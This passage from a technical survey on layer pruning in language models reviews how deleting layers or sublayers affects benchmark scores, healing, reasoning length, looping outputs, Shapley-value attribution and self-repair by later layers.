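$$\frac{a' - c}{a - c}$$

For example, if accuracy falls from 65% to 45% on a four-option test, the truncated model keeps 69% of the raw score. But guessing gives 25%, so the margin above chance has halved, from 40 points to 20. The gap between these two measures can be larger in practice. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, one pruned and healed version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 40.4% on MMLU, which is 54.5% of the original model's score but only about 31% of its margin above chance.

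When a model writes a long solution, each token it produces becomes part of the input for the next, so later steps may build on a mistake. The same study includes a pruned model's attempt to work out how many eggs 32 chickens lay in a week if each lays six a day. The model wrote 32 × 6 = 364 instead of 192, then multiplied 364 by 7 incorrectly to get 2,448. It chose the right operations, but the correct answer was 1,344.

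If each of $n$ steps succeeds with probability $p$, and errors are independent and unrecoverable, the whole solution succeeds with probability $p^n$. A 100-step solution therefore succeeds about 37% of the time if each step is 99% reliable, and about 13% of the time if each step is 98% reliable. So a deletion that lowers accuracy by one percentage point on a test of single steps could lower it by 23 points on a test of 100-step solutions.

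Real errors don't fit these assumptions exactly. A model that misreads a problem may get many steps wrong together, and reasoning models often check their work and backtrack. If a model corrected half of its errors, 99% reliability per step would give 61% over 100 steps. The calculation still explains why a long test can expose damage too small for a short one to detect, even if both depend on the same ability.

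### The same deletions under different tests

Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, deleted single layers and tested the resulting models in several ways. In their best-controlled comparison, they scored Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on MMLU using three methods: the likelihood of the answer options, the likelihood of the answer as a continuation of the text, and letting the model write until it gave an answer. Under both likelihood methods, mainly the deletion of the earliest layers lowered scores. When the models had to write, deleting middle and deeper layers also lowered scores substantially. The weights, questions and deletions were the same, so the scoring method alone changed which layers looked important.

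Their other tests each use one scoring method. The table gives the largest drop from deleting one layer. Where two figures appear, the second comes from an alternative accuracy measure based on cross-entropy.

| Test | Scoring | Model | Layers whose deletion hurt | Largest drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | likelihood | Llama-3.1-8B | early | 30 / 50 |
| MathQA (multiple-choice mathematics) | likelihood | Llama-3.1-8B | early and middle | 6 / 8 |
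| Key-value retrieval | likelihood | Llama-3.1-8B | first few | 80 |
| GSM8K | generation | Qwen3-8B | several, including 6, 23 and 35 | over 50 |
| GSM8K | generation | Llama-3.1-8B | early and middle | about 60 |

In key-value retrieval, the model has to find the value that belongs to a given key. Llama-3.1-8B did this almost perfectly as long as its first layers were in place. The older LLaMA-1 7B also lost accuracy when some middle layers were removed, notably 8 and 10, so even for the same task, the layers that matter differ between models.

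Song and colleagues conclude that knowledge and retrieval are concentrated in shallow layers and that reasoning relies heavily on deeper ones. Most of the table doesn't separate those abilities from how the tests measure them. HellaSwag and GSM8K, for example, differ in scoring and answer length as well as subject. How far the intact model scored above chance also limits how much its score can drop, so the small drops on MathQA don't prove that the layers matter less for its questions. Some reasoning results also don't point to deep layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the worst GSM8K losses came from early and middle layers, both in the original model and in a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

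In a second comparison, the researchers kept the scoring fixed and tested Llama-3.1-8B on science questions with and without supporting evidence in the prompt. Deleting layers did less harm when the evidence was included, and the difference was largest for the middle and deeper layers. A layer's apparent importance on a knowledge test therefore depends partly on whether the model has to supply the fact itself.

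### What healing restores

Deleting single layers from an unrepaired model does not show whether written reasoning is permanently harder to preserve or just slower to recover. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* tested this by removing about 25% of the layers from four instruction-tuned open-weight models and then healing the models with further training. The researchers chose which layers to remove by Block Influence, by working backwards from the end of the stack, or by a greedy search on benchmark scores. To heal each pruned model, they trained it on the intact model's answers to a large set of prompts, updating small added matrices.

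Training on the intact model's answers worked much better than training on the answers that came with the prompts. For Llama-3.1-8B with layers chosen by Block Influence, it raised the retained share of performance on written tasks from 32% to 63%. The written tasks were GSM8K, two programming tests (HumanEval+ and MBPP+) and XSUM (news summaries). The comparison tasks were seven multiple-choice tests scored by likelihood.

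The next table shows the results for Block Influence and a set of about 90,000 prompts called Dolci. The third column shows the study's average scores after the chance correction. Five of the tests have four answer options and the other two have two, so the average chance level is about 32%.

| Model | Multiple choice, raw score kept | Multiple choice, margin above chance kept | Written tasks, score kept |
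|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 86% | 70% | 46% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 84% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81% | 63% | 47% |
| Mistral-7B | 82% | 68% | 42% |

The correction removes between a quarter and a half of the gap between the two kinds of test. A clear gap remains in all four models, so credit for guessing explains only part of the original gap.

Length doesn't fully explain the losses either, because scores on the written tasks fell by different amounts. Healed Llama-3.1-8B kept 76% of its GSM8K score and 75% of its XSUM score, but only 39% of its MBPP+ score. In Mistral-7B, summarization fell the most of the four tasks, to 7% of its original score. When just two layers near the end of Llama-3.1-8B were deleted, the healed model kept 87% of its GSM8K score but less than 4% of its XSUM score. Error accumulation cannot explain the XSUM loss, because a summary doesn't require a chain of exact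 steps.

The researchers also tried a recovery setting they expected to be easier. They used the intact models to generate about 60,000 solutions to GSM8K training problems, trained all the weights of the pruned models on most of these solutions, and tested them on other GSM8K problems. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy recovered from 2.1% to 65.2%, compared with 89.4% before pruning. Llama-3.1-8B went from 0.9% to a peak of 51.5%, compared with 79.3%, and Mistral-7B reached only 11.3%, compared with 46.1%.

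More accuracy can be recovered than these figures show. Healing on the general Dolci prompts had worked better than the specialized training for both models, bringing Llama-3.1-8B to 60.1% and Mistral-7B to 18.2%, with layers chosen by cosine similarity in each case. Mistral-7B reached 28.5% when the researchers added reinforcement learning on GSM8K. No recipe restored the original accuracy, but results varied so much between recipes that it is hard to say how much of the loss is permanent.

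Nvidia made the public model Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B-Depth by deleting half the layers of Llama-3.1-8B and training the rest to imitate the original on about 94 billion tokens, a much longer recovery run than in the other experiments. After further healing on Dolci, it scored 23.9% on GSM8K and 15.3% on MBPP+, which the study puts at 49% and 34% of the original performance. So this much training did not by itself bring back the missing skills. But the cut was twice as deep as in the other experiments, and the choice of layers and the training data also differed. Minitron's developers report stronger results after additional training on mathematics, code and instructions, so the researchers treat the model as suggestive evidence only.

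### Longer reasoning and repeated attempts

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before answering, and they usually do better when allowed to write more. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) measured whether deleting layers reduces this benefit. They used Qwen3-8B and s1.1-7B, a version of Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on 1,000 worked examples of reasoning. They removed one to three layers, chosen by Block Influence or taken from near the end of the stack, or merged neighbouring layers with a method called LaCo. They then gave the models between 512 and 8,192 thinking tokens on AIME 2024, MATH500 (competition mathematics) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). Another language model judged the answers so that unusual formatting would not count as an error.

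Removing one layer substantially harmed s1.1-7B. With two removed, more thinking did not improve its accuracy and sometimes lowered it. Qwen3-8B held up better. With one layer removed, its AIME accuracy, averaged over the three methods, still rose from 35% at the smallest thinking budget to 45% at the largest. With two removed, it rose from 8% to 15%. Wang and colleagues write in their introduction that Qwen3-8B's performance on AIME collapses after one layer is removed, but these averages show a sharper drop when the second is removed.

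Deleting each layer in turn also showed that almost all of them mattered for AIME performance. This result is very different from the MMLU curves, though AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so a single problem is worth 3.3 points.

Repeated sampling helps distinguish an unreliable model from one that cannot solve a problem. If a model solved a problem in only 13% of its attempts and the attempts were independent, 32 attempts would include at least one success about 99% of the time. Wang and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B up to 32 attempts at each AIME problem. More attempts helped the pruned models somewhat, but those missing two or more layers still scored well below the intact model. If they had failed only through random slips like those in the 100-step calculation, at least one of the 32 attempts would usually have succeeded, so on some problems they must have had a very low chance of success on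 every attempt.

Fine-tuning on 1,000 or 10,000 reasoning examples helped but did not restore the original performance, and the gap to the intact model grew with the thinking budget. The recovery also depended on which layers were removed. When fine-tuned using small added matrices and the best of five learning rates, Qwen3-8B solved 17 of the 30 AIME problems after losing two layers near the end, but only 6 after losing two middle layers chosen by Block Influence. The researchers chose the learning rate using the test problems, so both counts are probably somewhat too high.

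The text used to compute Block Influence can also change which layers are chosen for deletion. When Wang and colleagues computed the scores on books, the least important layers of Qwen3-8B appeared to be 20, 17 and 21, but on competition mathematics they appeared to be 2, 3 and 1. The ranking for Llama-3.1-8B hardly changed. For some models, the choice of text can therefore affect both which layers are deleted and how much damage is measured afterward.

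### Lost ability or lost expression

A wrong written answer can mean that the model no longer computes what it needs. It can also mean that the model does the computation but garbles the output, never stops writing, or uses a format the scoring program rejects.

Song and colleagues found that removing any one of certain attention heads from layer 35 of Qwen3-8B, the model's last layer, lowered its GSM8K score by about 60 points. They call these reasoning heads. But all the earlier layers were intact, so at every token the model had done almost all of its processing before it reached the damage. The GSM8K score therefore doesn't show whether the missing head took part in the reasoning or whether its absence led the model to write the wrong token after sound reasoning.

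The best evidence for lost ability comes from a test that needs only one token. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* gave models 200 questions such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?" and checked only which digit from 0 to 9 had the highest next-token probability. Rambling and formatting could not affect the result, and guessing would give 10% accuracy. Deleting single layers near the middle of Llama-3.1-8B sharply lowered accuracy, and these were roughly the same layers whose deletion lowered GSM8K scores. With 25% of the layers missing, three model families averaged 29%, and healing recovered only part of the loss. In the Minitron case, pruning lowered accuracy from 58% to 13%, and the deficit persisted after nearly 100 billion tokens of training.

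Something between the question and the digit was therefore damaged. The test does not show where, because a model could still represent the right digit internally but fail to give it the highest output probability. The arithmetic is also hard to do without intermediate steps, and even the intact Llama-3.1-8B got only about 60% right.

How repetitive a model's text becomes is a poor guide to how much ability it has lost. Deleting layer 24 of Mistral-7B made its output much more repetitive without a matching drop in task scores, because the model gave a valid answer and then kept rambling. The layer deletions that most hurt Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics and code left their text largely fluent.

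Wang and colleagues found a similar mismatch. They counted an output as looping if any run of 30 words or word fragments occurred at least ten times. Deleting one layer chosen by Block Influence raised the share of looping outputs from 30% to 83% in s1.1-7B. Fine-tuning removed almost all of these loops, and the outputs again contained self-checks about as often as before, but accuracy stayed below the original level. In Qwen3-8B, deleting a layer near the end made about half of the outputs loop. Merging one layer with LaCo caused almost no loops, yet AIME accuracy was lower than after the deletion.

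For some pruned models, failure to stop hides correct answers. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studied reasoning models with up to 14 billion parameters after setting a large share of their individual weights to zero. The study removed no layers, so its results may not carry over to truncated models. On hard MATH-500 problems that the intact 7-billion-parameter model had solved, increasing the share of zeroed weights from 50% to 60% raised the share of solutions that never finished from 3.8% to 16.8%. The share that finished with a wrong answer rose only from 4.5% to 5.4%.

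At 60%, about 41% of the unfinished solutions already contained the correct answer, typically about 13% of the way through. When given a correct solution written by the intact model, the pruned model still assigned a probability above 0.9 to ending its reasoning at the right place. But when it had to continue from its own text, it increasingly repeated earlier paragraphs.

These hidden answers account for at most 12% to 34% of the accuracy that the three model sizes in this analysis lost when 60% or 70% of their weights were removed. This estimate is generous because it counts every unfinished solution that stated the right answer as correct, even though a solution may propose several answers and the model might have settled on another one.

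Nguyen and colleagues also tested the explanation directly. They cut the model off after a fixed number of tokens, inserted the marker that ends its reasoning, and prompted it for an answer. With 60% of weights removed, this raised MATH-500 accuracy from 70.2% to 75.0% in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 67.6% to 70.8% in the 14-billion-parameter one. The intact models scored 85.1% and 88.4%. Separately, they added a fixed vector to the residual stream to push the models towards finishing. This turned 36% and 44% of the two models' unfinished solutions into correct ones, while rerunning the unaltered models corrected about 17%. So some solutions that had not yet reached an answer were also recoverable without changing the weights.

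Researchers could apply the forced-answer test to truncated models with little extra work. If accuracy recovers when a truncated model is forced to answer, the deletion mainly damaged its ability to finish a response. If accuracy stays low, the missing layers more likely helped find the answer, as the one-token arithmetic results suggest. Experiments that reroute layers need a similar check, since rerouting can raise accuracy just by fixing the answer's format.

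## Whether a removable layer is a redundant layer

Suppose a researcher deletes a layer, gives the model a demanding test with written answers, and finds the same score as before. It is tempting to call that layer redundant. The argument has three steps:

1. Deleting the layer leaves the score unchanged.
2. So the layer contributes nothing that the score needs.
3. So the full model does not use the layer.

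The first step is a measurement of average accuracy, which can stay the same even when individual answers change. For example, accuracy doesn't change if deleting a layer spoils five answers out of a hundred and corrects five others.

Concluding that a layer is redundant because the model works without it assumes that the remaining layers do what they did before. But the removed layer may have done something essential that another layer does only after the removal.

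Step 3 can fail even when step 2 is true, because a layer that adds nothing to a mathematics score may still help the model write French or keep its probabilities well calibrated.

### Four explanations of survival

Removing a layer can leave a score intact for at least four reasons, and each produces a different pattern of measurements. Most of the checks below require both the layer's total effect and its direct effect, which is measured with later layers' outputs held fixed.

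| Why the score survives | What separates this case from the others |
|---|---|
| The layer is nearly inactive on these inputs | The output probabilities barely change, whether or not later outputs are held fixed |
| Another layer already does the same work | Deleting either layer is harmless and deleting both is costly, even with all other outputs held fixed |
| Later layers compensate | Deletion is harmless normally but costly when later outputs are held fixed |
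| The test does not need the layer | The output probabilities change on the same inputs, but this score survives even when other layers are deleted too |

Holding all later layers fixed works best for testing middle and late layers. An early layer affects the output almost entirely through later layers, so its direct effect is close to zero even when the model depends on it. To test an early layer, an experimenter would have to hold fixed only the later layer suspected of compensating for its removal. Several explanations can also apply to the same layer, on different inputs or even on a single input.

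Deleting layers in pairs does not by itself distinguish duplication from compensation, because either one would cause the extra damage that Su and colleagues usually found when they deleted two nearby groups together.

### Two layers, either of which suffices

In a model with two layers, A and B, where either one alone is enough for the full score of 1, deleting one layer leaves the score at 1, but deleting both lowers it to 0. If each layer's contribution is measured by deleting that layer alone, both contributions are therefore zero, even though the two layers together account for the whole score.

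The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, divides the credit differently. It starts with no layers, adds them one at a time in a random order, and credits each layer with the rise in score when it arrives. A layer's Shapley value is its average credit over all orders. For a set $N$ of $n$ layers, this is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

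Two layers can be added in only two orders. Adding A raises the score by 1 if A comes first and by 0 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, one half. B's value is the same. The two values add up to the full model's score, as Shapley values always do when the empty model scores zero.

A value of one half does not reveal that the layers are backups, however. Two quite different pairs of layers have the same values:

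| Relation between A and B | Cost of deleting one | Cost of deleting both | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either suffices | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Each supplies half | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Both are necessary | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

The Shapley value also can't show which layer the intact model uses. Suppose A writes the answer on every normal run, and B adds nothing unless A is missing. The four scores are the same as before, so each layer still gets one half. To learn that A wrote the answer, an experimenter has to look at what each layer adds when both are present.

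### Shapley scores in real models

Calculating Shapley values exactly for a 32-layer model would require scoring $2^{32}$ truncated models, about 4.3 billion. In *Pruning as a Cooperative Game*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) estimate the values instead. They measure perplexity for a sample of truncated models, train a small network to predict the result for any other combination of layers, and estimate the Shapley values from its predictions. Then they delete the layers with the lowest values.

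Their measurements show that a layer's importance depends on which others are present. When they removed one layer, the importance ranks of early and late layers stayed fairly stable, but those of middle layers changed considerably. In one example, deleting layer 27 alone did the least damage, followed by layer 10 and then layer 11. Deleting layers 27 and 10 together gave a perplexity of 15.454 on book text, while deleting layers 10 and 11 gave 15.428. The best pair to delete therefore did not include layer 27, which had seemed least important on its own, though the difference in perplexity is under 0.2%.

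Larger cuts gave larger differences. With 12 layers removed from Llama 2 7B, the Shapley choice had a perplexity of 38.1 on WikiText-2, compared with 58.1 for SLEB's one-at-a-time search. With 12 layers removed from Llama-3-8B, the Shapley choice did much worse on WikiText-2, at 304.5 against 126.9, but better on two other text collections. So the Shapley scores help to choose layers, but they depend on the test text at least as much as other scores do.

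Shapley values also give much of their weight to models that hardly work. They give equal weight to every possible number of other layers present, so in a 32-layer model half the weight goes to cases where fewer than 16 of the other 31 layers are present. *Efficient Shapley Value-based Non-Uniform Pruning of Large Language Models* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025) avoids such cases by varying only the layers in a small window around the one being scored. With a window of five, a 32-layer model needs about 512 evaluations. The paper uses the scores to decide how many individual weights to set to zero in each layer, rather than to delete whole layers. With 70% of the weights set to zero, adding this method to SparseGPT, an existing pruning method, lowered LLaMA-7B's perplexity from 18.42 to 15.10.

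The window limits what a study of redundancy can detect. Every layer outside it stays in place, so two layers that back each other up but sit ten positions apart are never removed together, and each scores zero, just as in single deletions.

### A group of similar layers

In *How Redundant Is the Transformer Stack in Speech Representation Models?*, Dorszewski, Jacobsen and colleagues (2025) found a pattern in speech models much like the backup example, but on a larger scale. They studied the base (12-layer) and large (24-layer) versions of wav2vec2 and wavLM, trained to identify 35 spoken words. The intact models identified 97–99% of the words correctly.

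The researchers compared the representations after each layer with those after every other layer. In all four models, the layers fell into two groups with similar representations within each group. The early group contained two-thirds to three-quarters of the layers, and the late group usually contained the last four or five. The researchers could remove 25–42% of the layers and keep 95% of the accuracy, without retraining, by deleting those with the lowest Block Influence or the lowest score on a version that compares nearest neighbours.

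They also deleted layers in order, starting either from the back or from the front while keeping the first layer. Accuracy collapsed once either group was gone, except that the large WavLM model failed after losing only half of its early group.

If a model can lose any one layer in a group but not the whole group, the layers could be duplicates. But they may instead each make part of a gradual change. Suppose eight layers move the residual stream step by step towards a region that the next group can use, and five steps are enough. Any three layers could then be removed without harm, even though all eight contribute in the full model. Similar representations in neighbouring layers are consistent with both explanations, because small steps also leave the stream much the same from one layer to the next.

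In another experiment, Dorszewski and colleagues replaced the entire stack with one or two newly trained layers, and most versions kept over 95% of the original accuracy. With no replacement, a linear classifier still reached 79%. They conclude that the stack is almost completely redundant for downstream uses. The result mostly shows that this test needs little from the stack, because the sound features fed into it already largely separate the 35 words. A newly trained layer can also solve the task differently from the original layers, so its success is weak evidence about how they divided the work.

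### Short paths and gradual refinement

One possible explanation for why so many layers are removable comes from older work on residual networks. Veit and colleagues proposed in 2016 that a residual network behaves like an ensemble, a collection of models that pool their outputs. Each route from input to output is one member of the ensemble. McGrath and colleagues summarize the work as showing that most of the routes that matter are short and that layers often do not depend on one another.

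Short routes are much more likely than long ones to survive when blocks are deleted. If an experimenter deletes 10 of 54 blocks at random, a route through 5 blocks has about a 34% chance of avoiding all the deleted ones. For a route through 27 blocks, the average length, the chance is about 1 in 2,800. If short routes carry most of the signal, the network can lose several blocks and still work, though each missing block removes part of the signal.

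In the refinement account, the stream holds a draft of the answer, and each layer reduces its remaining error. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, call this the iterative inference hypothesis and trace it to work on residual networks from 2017 and 2018.

A small calculation shows how the two accounts differ. Let the correct output be 1, start the stream at 0, and let each of four layers add half of the remaining error:

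$$f(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - x)$$

The layers add 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625, and the stream ends at 0.9375. Without the first layer, the other three start from 0 and reach 0.875. The output falls by only 0.0625 because the later layers add 0.4375 more than they normally would. If the four contributions were independent, as in a simple ensemble, the output would fall by 0.5.

Deleting any one of these four layers worsens the result by the same 0.0625, although in the intact network the first layer contributes eight times as much as the last. A researcher who looked only at the deletion scores would not see this difference, or that none of the layers is idle or a spare.

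### How much later layers repair

McGrath and colleagues tested for compensation in their 32-layer Chinchilla model. They used 1,209 prompts that require a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they resample-ablated one attention sublayer at the last position, replacing its output with ones it produced on 15 other prompts. They measured how much every later sublayer directly contributed to the logit of the model's preferred token, before and after the ablation.

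If an ablation only removed useful material, its total effect should be at least as large as its direct effect, since later layers would work less well too. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller. In one example, ablating the attention in layer 18 made the attention in layer 20 contribute more than usual. The researchers call this compensation the Hydra effect. Some late MLP sublayers, which normally lower the logit of the preferred token, also lowered it less after the ablation.

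Together, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit at the middle layers, where they were strongest. At those layers, a deletion score would therefore understate the sublayer's direct contribution by a factor of about three. For every ablated attention layer past layer 13, the changes restored only part of the loss on average. Dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, cannot explain these changes because this model was trained without it.

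The weaker suppression in the late MLPs is not a backup. Suppose an attention sublayer raises a logit by 1 and a later MLP responds by lowering it by 0.7, so that together they add 0.3. If the attention output is removed, the MLP has nothing to cancel, and the logit falls by only 0.3. The researchers' measure would count 0.7 of the lost 1 as repaired. But no other component has taken over the attention sublayer's work. The drop is small because the pair added only 0.3 in the intact model.

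Rushing and Nanda looked for self-repair in ordinary text by ablating single attention heads in models from several families. For Pythia-1B, they resample-ablated each head over a million tokens of the Pile. They defined self-repair as the actual change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit, and removing that contribution lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

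Models of different sizes and families repaired the loss of many later heads, but the repair was incomplete on average and varied widely from token to token. The loss of the same head could be barely repaired on one token and more than fully repaired on the next, so that the model did better without it. An average repair of, say, 60% can therefore include tokens where repair largely failed and others where removing the head helped.

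Some of the repair involves no other layer. If removing a head shortens the stream, the final normalization divides by a smaller factor, $S'$ instead of $S$, and everything left in the stream counts for more. With later outputs held fixed, the change in the correct logit is

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Take a logit of 10, a head that contributed 0.5, and a ratio $S/S'$ of 1.02. The first term is 0.2 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31. A 2% change in scale has made up for almost two-fifths of the loss.

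Rushing and Nanda estimate that this mechanism offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, though they treat the figure as a rough guide. On the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M contributed most, resample ablation of that head lowered the scaling factor in 91% of cases, and zero ablation lowered it in 100%. Deleting a layer is a zero ablation, so it may be especially prone to this kind of repair.

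The researchers speculate that the refinement account explains part of the remaining repair. This would fit their finding that some heads contribute less when the head's own output is added to its input, as if the job were already done. But heads that perform basic operations, such as attending to the previous token, do not seem to be repaired, and some known circuits need components in several layers to work in sequence.

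*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) finds that neighbouring layers partly cancel each other even when no layer has been removed. The study compared the vectors that adjacent layers add to the residual stream in seven open-weight model families. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, these vectors pointed in partly opposite directions through much of the first two-thirds of the stack, with an average cosine of about −0.2. GPT-2 and Phi did not show this pattern. OLMo 7B also lacked it after 5% of its training but had begun to show it by 21%, so the architecture alone does not produce it.

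To test whether a layer responds to the one before it, the researchers scaled the earlier layer's contribution up or down in the later layer's input. Doubling the contribution made the later layer's output oppose it more strongly. When the contribution was removed, the later layer sometimes added a vector partly in the direction of the missing one. The effect was strongest early in the stack. Simple cancellation would have dropped to zero with nothing left to cancel, so the later layer appears to compensate for the missing contribution. However, the researchers caution that such an extreme change puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use.

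They suggest that one layer adds several candidate features and the next removes the unsuitable ones, but they did not test this. Whatever the reason, deleting a layer in these models also removes the output that its neighbour would have corrected, so the damage can be small even if the deleted layer adds a large vector on every token.

### The second half of the stack

Late layers are the usual candidates for redundancy. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, examined what other layers do with their output, mainly in Llama 3.1 70B on ten GSM8K problems. They skipped layer $s$, let the consequences run through the model, and measured how much each later layer's contribution changed:

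$$\frac{\|f_l(\bar{x}_l) - f_l(x_l)\|}{\|f_l(x_l)\|}, \qquad l > s$$

Here $\bar{x}_l$ is the stream that reaches layer $l$ after the skip. They recorded the largest change over all positions and prompts, so that the measurement would still detect a layer needed only occasionally.

Skipping a layer in the first half of the model affected later layers much more than skipping one in the second half. The researchers then skipped a layer only for tokens up to a chosen point and measured the effect on the tokens after it. In this test, skipping a layer in the second half had almost no effect, except for a few layers at the very top.

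Several other measurements changed near the same depth. The vectors that layers added, especially those from attention, became smaller relative to the stream. These vectors had pointed partly against the stream through much of the first half of the model, but began to reinforce it around the middle. The researchers also used the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to the stream partway through the model, and found that its predictions began to approach the final ones near this depth.

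Nearly all layers, including the late ones, still mattered for predicting the current token. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half of the layers mostly refines that prediction, with each layer working largely independently of the others. This is close to the ensemble account for late layers, but it leaves more room for early layers to depend on one another. They consider this a wasteful use of half the stack, though those layers still contribute to the prediction.

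They also asked whether harder problems draw on more layers. If $e_l$ is the effect of layer $l$ on later computation at future tokens, their depth score is the average layer index weighted by effect:

$$d = \frac{\sum_l l\,e_l}{\sum_l e_l}$$

The score is the average position of the layers, weighted by each layer's effect. If four layers have effects of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the score is 2. If the order is reversed, it is 3. In tests with 20 examples at each level, the score did not increase with the difficulty of competition mathematics problems or with the number of facts the model had to combine to answer a question. However, the score would also stay the same if a hard problem doubled the effect of every layer.

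Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, reached a similar conclusion for Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Across model sizes, layers switched from opposing the residual stream to reinforcing it at a fairly stable fraction of the model's depth. The switch came no deeper in versions trained for long reasoning, and its position changed little between everyday language questions and AIME problems. Their other measures of effective depth were less consistent. For Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on HellaSwag, three definitions gave 69%, 95% and 97% of the model's depth. For one small reasoning model, a single definition gave layer 20 on HellaSwag, layer 1 on GSM8K and layer 24 on AIME.

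The pattern also appears in protein models. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) examined 26 of them from seven families and found that a subset of layers often performed most of the computation relevant to downstream tasks, while the rest mainly made small refinements.

Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, partly disagree with earlier studies about how difficulty affects the use of layers. They point out that those studies averaged over many answer tokens, and that a model that writes out its steps can spread a hard problem over more tokens instead of more layers. Their own task can be answered in a single token. The model reads a short story made of family relations, such as "John has a sister named Elizabeth", and has to combine 2 to 10 of them to name the relation between two people.

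In several larger models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the logit lens first showed correct answers several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Most smaller models showed little difference. Curth and colleagues also replaced a relation in the story, then restored the original stream at one position and one layer at a time to trace where the information went. In most models, information from different positions mixed at earlier layers when the chain was longer, and so over more of the stack.

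The researchers call this evidence limited for pretrained models. It became clearer after they trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task, especially when they updated all the weights, though updating all the weights also destroyed the models' general language ability. Neither method deletes a layer, so the results do not show which layers the longer chains require. But they are a reason to include hard single-token questions in deletion tests, since a layer that contributes little on a two-step story may contribute more on a ten-step one.

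## Removing only attention or only MLP sublayers

Deleting a whole block removes attention and the MLP together, so it does not show which of them the model needed. To separate them, write $x_l$ for the stream at one position and $X_l$ for the streams at the earlier positions at the same depth. A block of the GPT-2 or Llama type computes

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + a_l(x_l, X_l) + m_l\big(x_l + a_l(x_l, X_l)\big)$$

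Only the attention term contains $X_l$. Removing one sublayer leaves

$$\text{no attention:}\quad x_{l+1} = x_l + m_l(x_l) \qquad\qquad \text{no MLP:}\quad x_{l+1} = x_l + a_l(x_l, X_l)$$

If a block loses its attention sublayer, each position receives no new information from other positions at that depth, though it keeps whatever earlier blocks brought in. Removing the MLP sublayer instead still lets that information arrive, but the block does no further computation on it. Removing every attention sublayer forces the model to predict each next token from the current token alone.

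### Equal numbers of sublayers

He, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *What Matters in Transformers?*, scored each sublayer by how much it changes the direction of the residual stream. This is Block Influence applied to a sublayer instead of a whole block. They deleted the lowest-scoring sublayers in one step, without healing, and averaged accuracy over eight multiple-choice tests. Random guessing would average about 37.5%.

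| Model | Blocks | Intact | 8 attention sublayers deleted | 8 MLPs deleted | 8 whole blocks deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 40 | 68.2% | 68.1% | 61.9% | 60.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 70.3% | 69.8% | 53.4% | 58.6% |
| Llama-2-70B | 80 | 73.9% | 73.7% | 72.5% | 67.7% |

Mistral-7B kept 98% of its margin above chance after eight attention sublayers were removed, but 48% after eight MLPs were removed. It did worse without eight MLPs than without eight whole blocks, mostly because its HellaSwag score fell to 33.6%. The method ranks blocks and MLPs separately, so the two deletions may have removed MLPs at different depths. Attention output may also do harm when no MLP follows to process it.

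Larger models could lose a larger share of their attention sublayers without a large drop in score. Llama-2-70B scored 73.8% with 32 of its 80 attention sublayers deleted and 71.5% with 40 deleted. Llama-3-8B, on a shorter list of four tests, fell from 67.6% to 65.8% with 12 of 32 deleted and to 55.4% with 16 deleted. *Entropy-Based Block Pruning for Efficient Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar limit of about 12 attention sublayers in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

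The averages combine very different results on individual tests. With 16 MLPs deleted, Llama-2-70B scored 69.1% on MMLU, slightly above the intact model, while its BoolQ accuracy fell from 83.8% to 53.6%. On MMLU alone, Llama-2-13B did better without eight MLPs (54.5%) than without 16 attention sublayers (48.2%). *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), a later study of attention pruning, cites a drop in Mistral's MMLU accuracy to below 30% after four MLPs were deleted, but the main results table in He and colleagues' paper lists 61.7% for that deletion.

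### Equal numbers of parameters

An MLP usually has more weights than an attention sublayer. *Data-Free Pruning of Self-Attention Layers in LLMs* (Saikumar and Varghese, 2025) reports about 135 million weights per MLP and 67 million per attention sublayer in LLaMA-7B. The gap is wider in models where several attention heads share the same keys and values. For example, the published dimensions of Llama-2-70B give about 705 million weights per MLP and 151 million per attention sublayer, so 40 of its attention sublayers are about as large as eight or nine MLPs.

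The next table compares pairs of deletions that are closer in size. The accuracies come from He and colleagues, and the weight counts are calculated from the models' dimensions.

| Model | Deleted | Weights removed | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 16 attention sublayers | 1.7 billion | 66.1% |
| Llama-2-13B | 8 MLPs | 1.7 billion | 61.9% |
| Llama-2-70B | 40 attention sublayers | 6.0 billion | 71.5% |
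| Llama-2-70B | 8 MLPs | 5.6 billion | 72.5% |
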